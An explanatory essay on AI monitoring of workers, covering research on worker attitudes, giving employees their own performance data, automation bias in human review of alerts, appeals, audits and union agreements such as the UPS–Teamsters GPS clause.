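Software that claims to look after employees is a useful test of safeguards because workers might share its stated purpose. In *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) interviewed 33 people from 12 organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. A third made decisions about workplace technology, a third built AI systems, and a third were workers whom such systems might monitor. Each looked at four illustrated stories with happy endings about imaginary wellbeing software.

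Many were worried anyway. They expected employers to reuse the data to get more work out of people, and they pointed out that a manager has to judge staff as well as support them. One salesperson feared that a manager who saw long working hours might withhold a project the salesperson wanted. An engineer said an app that wrongly suggested they were struggling would feel like "being gaslit".

Group reporting didn't remove these fears. An AI ethics director worried that combined data might show women as less productive when some of them were working through period pain, and that the company would draw a biased conclusion about women in general. Neither a minimum group size nor added noise would prevent that mistake.

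Some participants did want the software. One worker said her cultural background made it shameful to complain of overwork, so she would welcome an app that raised the subject with her manager. Participants suggested training managers in what the data leave out, letting workers add information themselves, and referring people to a human for help instead of giving automated advice. Most participants worked for very large organisations, and all did office work. Their answers identify risks worth testing but can't show how often those risks occur.

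Vedant Das Swain and colleagues found that office workers cared about who saw the results first, according to Georgia Tech's *Examining the Boundaries of Using AI 'Sensing' to Understand Office Workers' Performance*. If software predicted a problem with their performance or wellbeing, they wanted time to change something or explain the circumstances, such as paternity leave, before anyone else saw it. They wanted others to get the data only later, "if at all". Many systems could easily include this delay, for example by showing a driver her flagged clips two days before her supervisor gets them. It wouldn't work for an emergency, such as a driver falling asleep.

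### Telling workers, and asking them

Advance notice is easy to give. In the pooled studies, workers' attitudes were better when employers were open about monitoring, and Kala and Lyons found that failing to explain surveillance can reduce output. But Ravid and colleagues also found that people tend to find monitoring stressful whatever its features. None of this research shows that notice protects workers from a wrong score or an unreasonable target.

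Co-design goes further, because workers help decide what the system measures before the employer builds or buys it. The German bakery chain studied by Friebel and colleagues did something similar with its existing controls. The researchers asked workers and managers how useful and how time-consuming each in-store checklist was. The firm then removed two checklists that scored badly on both counts from a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales rose and far fewer store managers quit, with no increase in measurable workplace problems.

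This is better evidence than a survey of attitudes because sales and resignations reflect what people did. The trial tested removing checklists, not consulting staff, so a perceptive manager might have got the same result without asking anyone. Still, the staff did identify controls that the company could do without. Such advice is harder to get about a new AI system because nobody has worked with it yet. An employer could start with a short trial and agree in advance that workers' experience will decide which measures stay.

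### When workers see their own results

*The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) reports a field experiment at a large American gas utility. Sensors in mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices recorded how the mechanics used their time, but until then only supervisors could see the daily figures. The researchers gave mechanics at four work centres the same figures at the same time as their supervisors. Mechanics at seven other centres still had to rely on what their supervisors told them.

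The system divided time into productive work that earned revenue, support work that didn't, and nonproductive time. The company and its employees had agreed on these definitions before the experiment. With direct access, nonproductive time fell by 11% relative to the other centres, but productive time barely changed. Mechanics seem to have moved time to whatever category was most convenient. One said the data led people to "conform, not excel".

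The effect was greater among mechanics with less intrinsic motivation and among those who felt that their supervisors gave them little support. For the second group, access to the data may have partly made up for poor supervision.

The mechanics in the experiment could see their teammates' figures as well as their own, so it didn't test private feedback. Many talked about not wanting to "stand out". Access to the figures reduced the supervisors' advantage but exposed each mechanic's results to colleagues. Showing people only their own results, before anyone else saw them, would be closer to what Das Swain's participants wanted and might have a different effect.

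How employers use the AI's output also matters. In Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*, workers who dealt with customers by phone and chat described AI that advised them and assessed their calls. Some employers used the assessments only for coaching, and workers could put them in context for themselves. Others used them directly in performance evaluations. In the experiment with an imagined sales job, this use left people feeling less free. Employers also differed in whether workers had to follow the AI's advice or could use their own judgement. Both groups of workers had seen the AI make mistakes, but those who could use their judgement felt more in control of the service they provided.

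Researchers are also designing systems around the worker from the start. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes an application that lets people explore their own computer activity over periods from hours to years. It also includes their reports of how they feel, daily predictions about wellbeing and productivity, and privacy controls. Such a tool shows that worker-first design is possible, but putting the worker first will be harder when an employer pays for the tool and asks to see the results.

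### Why human review can become a formality

Lawmakers rely heavily on human review to catch software's mistakes. Most experiments on human review concern hiring, lending or criminal justice, but reviewers of monitoring alerts have a similar task, because they too must decide whether to accept the software's conclusion.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They had the professionals make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it. Because they were no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice, their willingness to overrule the AI did little to prevent discrimination.

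In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online prediction experiment with 292 people. Participants chose an algorithm's recommendations over those of an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and this share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and their review made the decisions worse.

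Part of the problem is when reviewers see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two simulated experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI, given either before or after they reached their own view. The AI's wrong answers affected their judgement. A reviewer who has already read "phone in hand" may mistake a wallet for a phone.

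Workload makes this worse. In the earlier example of 10,000 safety clips, the software produced 392 alerts, which would take a supervisor six and a half hours to review at one minute each. If she has only one hour, she can spend about nine seconds on each alert and will probably approve most of them. She may also have a personal reason to approve them, because she can blame the software if she accepts a false alert but has to explain herself if she overrules a correct one.

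*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, and explain why they agree as well as why they disagree. It also proposes giving them enough time and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. In driver monitoring, a supervisor could watch the clip and write down what she sees before the software shows its label. Reviews would take longer, and an employer that monitors thousands of people may have to act on fewer alerts.

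An employer can test whether its reviewers are checking the alerts properly. Only about a quarter of those 392 alerts were right, so a supervisor who upholds 380 of them isn't checking properly. But counting rejections isn't enough, since the professionals in Italy and Germany rejected plenty of advice without picking out the bad advice. It would be better to mix in clips for which the company already knows the correct answer, then count how many of the system's mistakes each reviewer catches.

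Training may help somewhat, but it probably won't stop people from following biased AI advice. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, people's choices mirrored the bias of the AI advising them. One intervention reduced that bias by 13%, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Appeals and audits

An appeal can give a reviewer the worker's own account, which reviewers often lack. The driver knows that pallets blocked her view, and Chloe knows whom she was phoning. Workers in both interview studies wanted a chance to supply this kind of context, which is evidence of demand for appeals but doesn't show how many errors appeals correct.

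A high success rate for appeals can be misleading. Suppose a system issues 100 wrongful warnings, 20 workers appeal and 15 of them win. The employer can report that three-quarters of appeals succeed, although 85 wrongful warnings still stand. Some workers may not know their warning is wrong, and others may be afraid to complain. When an appeal reveals a general fault, such as software that mistakes a woollen hat for a bare head, the employer should correct all similar warnings without waiting for more appeals.

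Audits can find such faults before anyone appeals, provided the auditor can see the settings as well as the results. *Accountability Capture* (2025) discusses software that warns employees who don't swipe into the office often enough. If the employer records how many visits it requires and when it changed the number, employees can investigate and question the rule.

But keeping records can entrench the monitoring. According to *Accountability Capture*, employers may add terms to employment contracts that authorise the monitoring and name the data it uses. These terms would give workers a clearer description of the system but make it harder to refuse. An auditor should therefore ask whether the employer needs the system, as well as whether its paperwork is complete. The paper analyses how record-keeping might change a workplace but doesn't measure whether audits reduce wrongful warnings.

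### Agreements that unions can enforce

A collective agreement can turn a promise into a rule that workers can enforce. The contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters, the union that represents its American drivers, has long barred UPS from dismissing a driver solely because of data from GPS or similar systems, except in cases of dishonesty.

The clause restricts what UPS may do with the data but not what it may record. UPS could keep tracking its vehicles, and a manager could still use the data alongside other evidence. When a dispute arose over driver-facing cameras, the union had to bargain again and won limits on them in the 2023 contract. An agreement that covers only today's equipment may need to be renegotiated every few years. It is also hard to know how many unfair dismissals the clause has prevented, because that would require comparing the drivers it covers with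 similar drivers who worked without it.

Survey evidence suggests that unions can soften some effects of algorithmic management. Zha, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and gig worker well-being*, surveyed 639 gig workers in three waves. Those managed more by algorithms reported lower wellbeing, partly because they had less autonomy and less secure work. This indirect link was weaker among workers who believed more strongly that a union could improve their working lives (roughly what the paper calls "union instrumentality").

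That result is more relevant to harm than a survey that asks only whether people find monitoring acceptable. But workers who believe in their union may differ from others in many ways, and the study didn't test any particular agreement. A company with several depots could run a stronger test by introducing the same limits on monitoring at different times, in random order, and comparing sick leave, resignations and wrongful warnings before and after.
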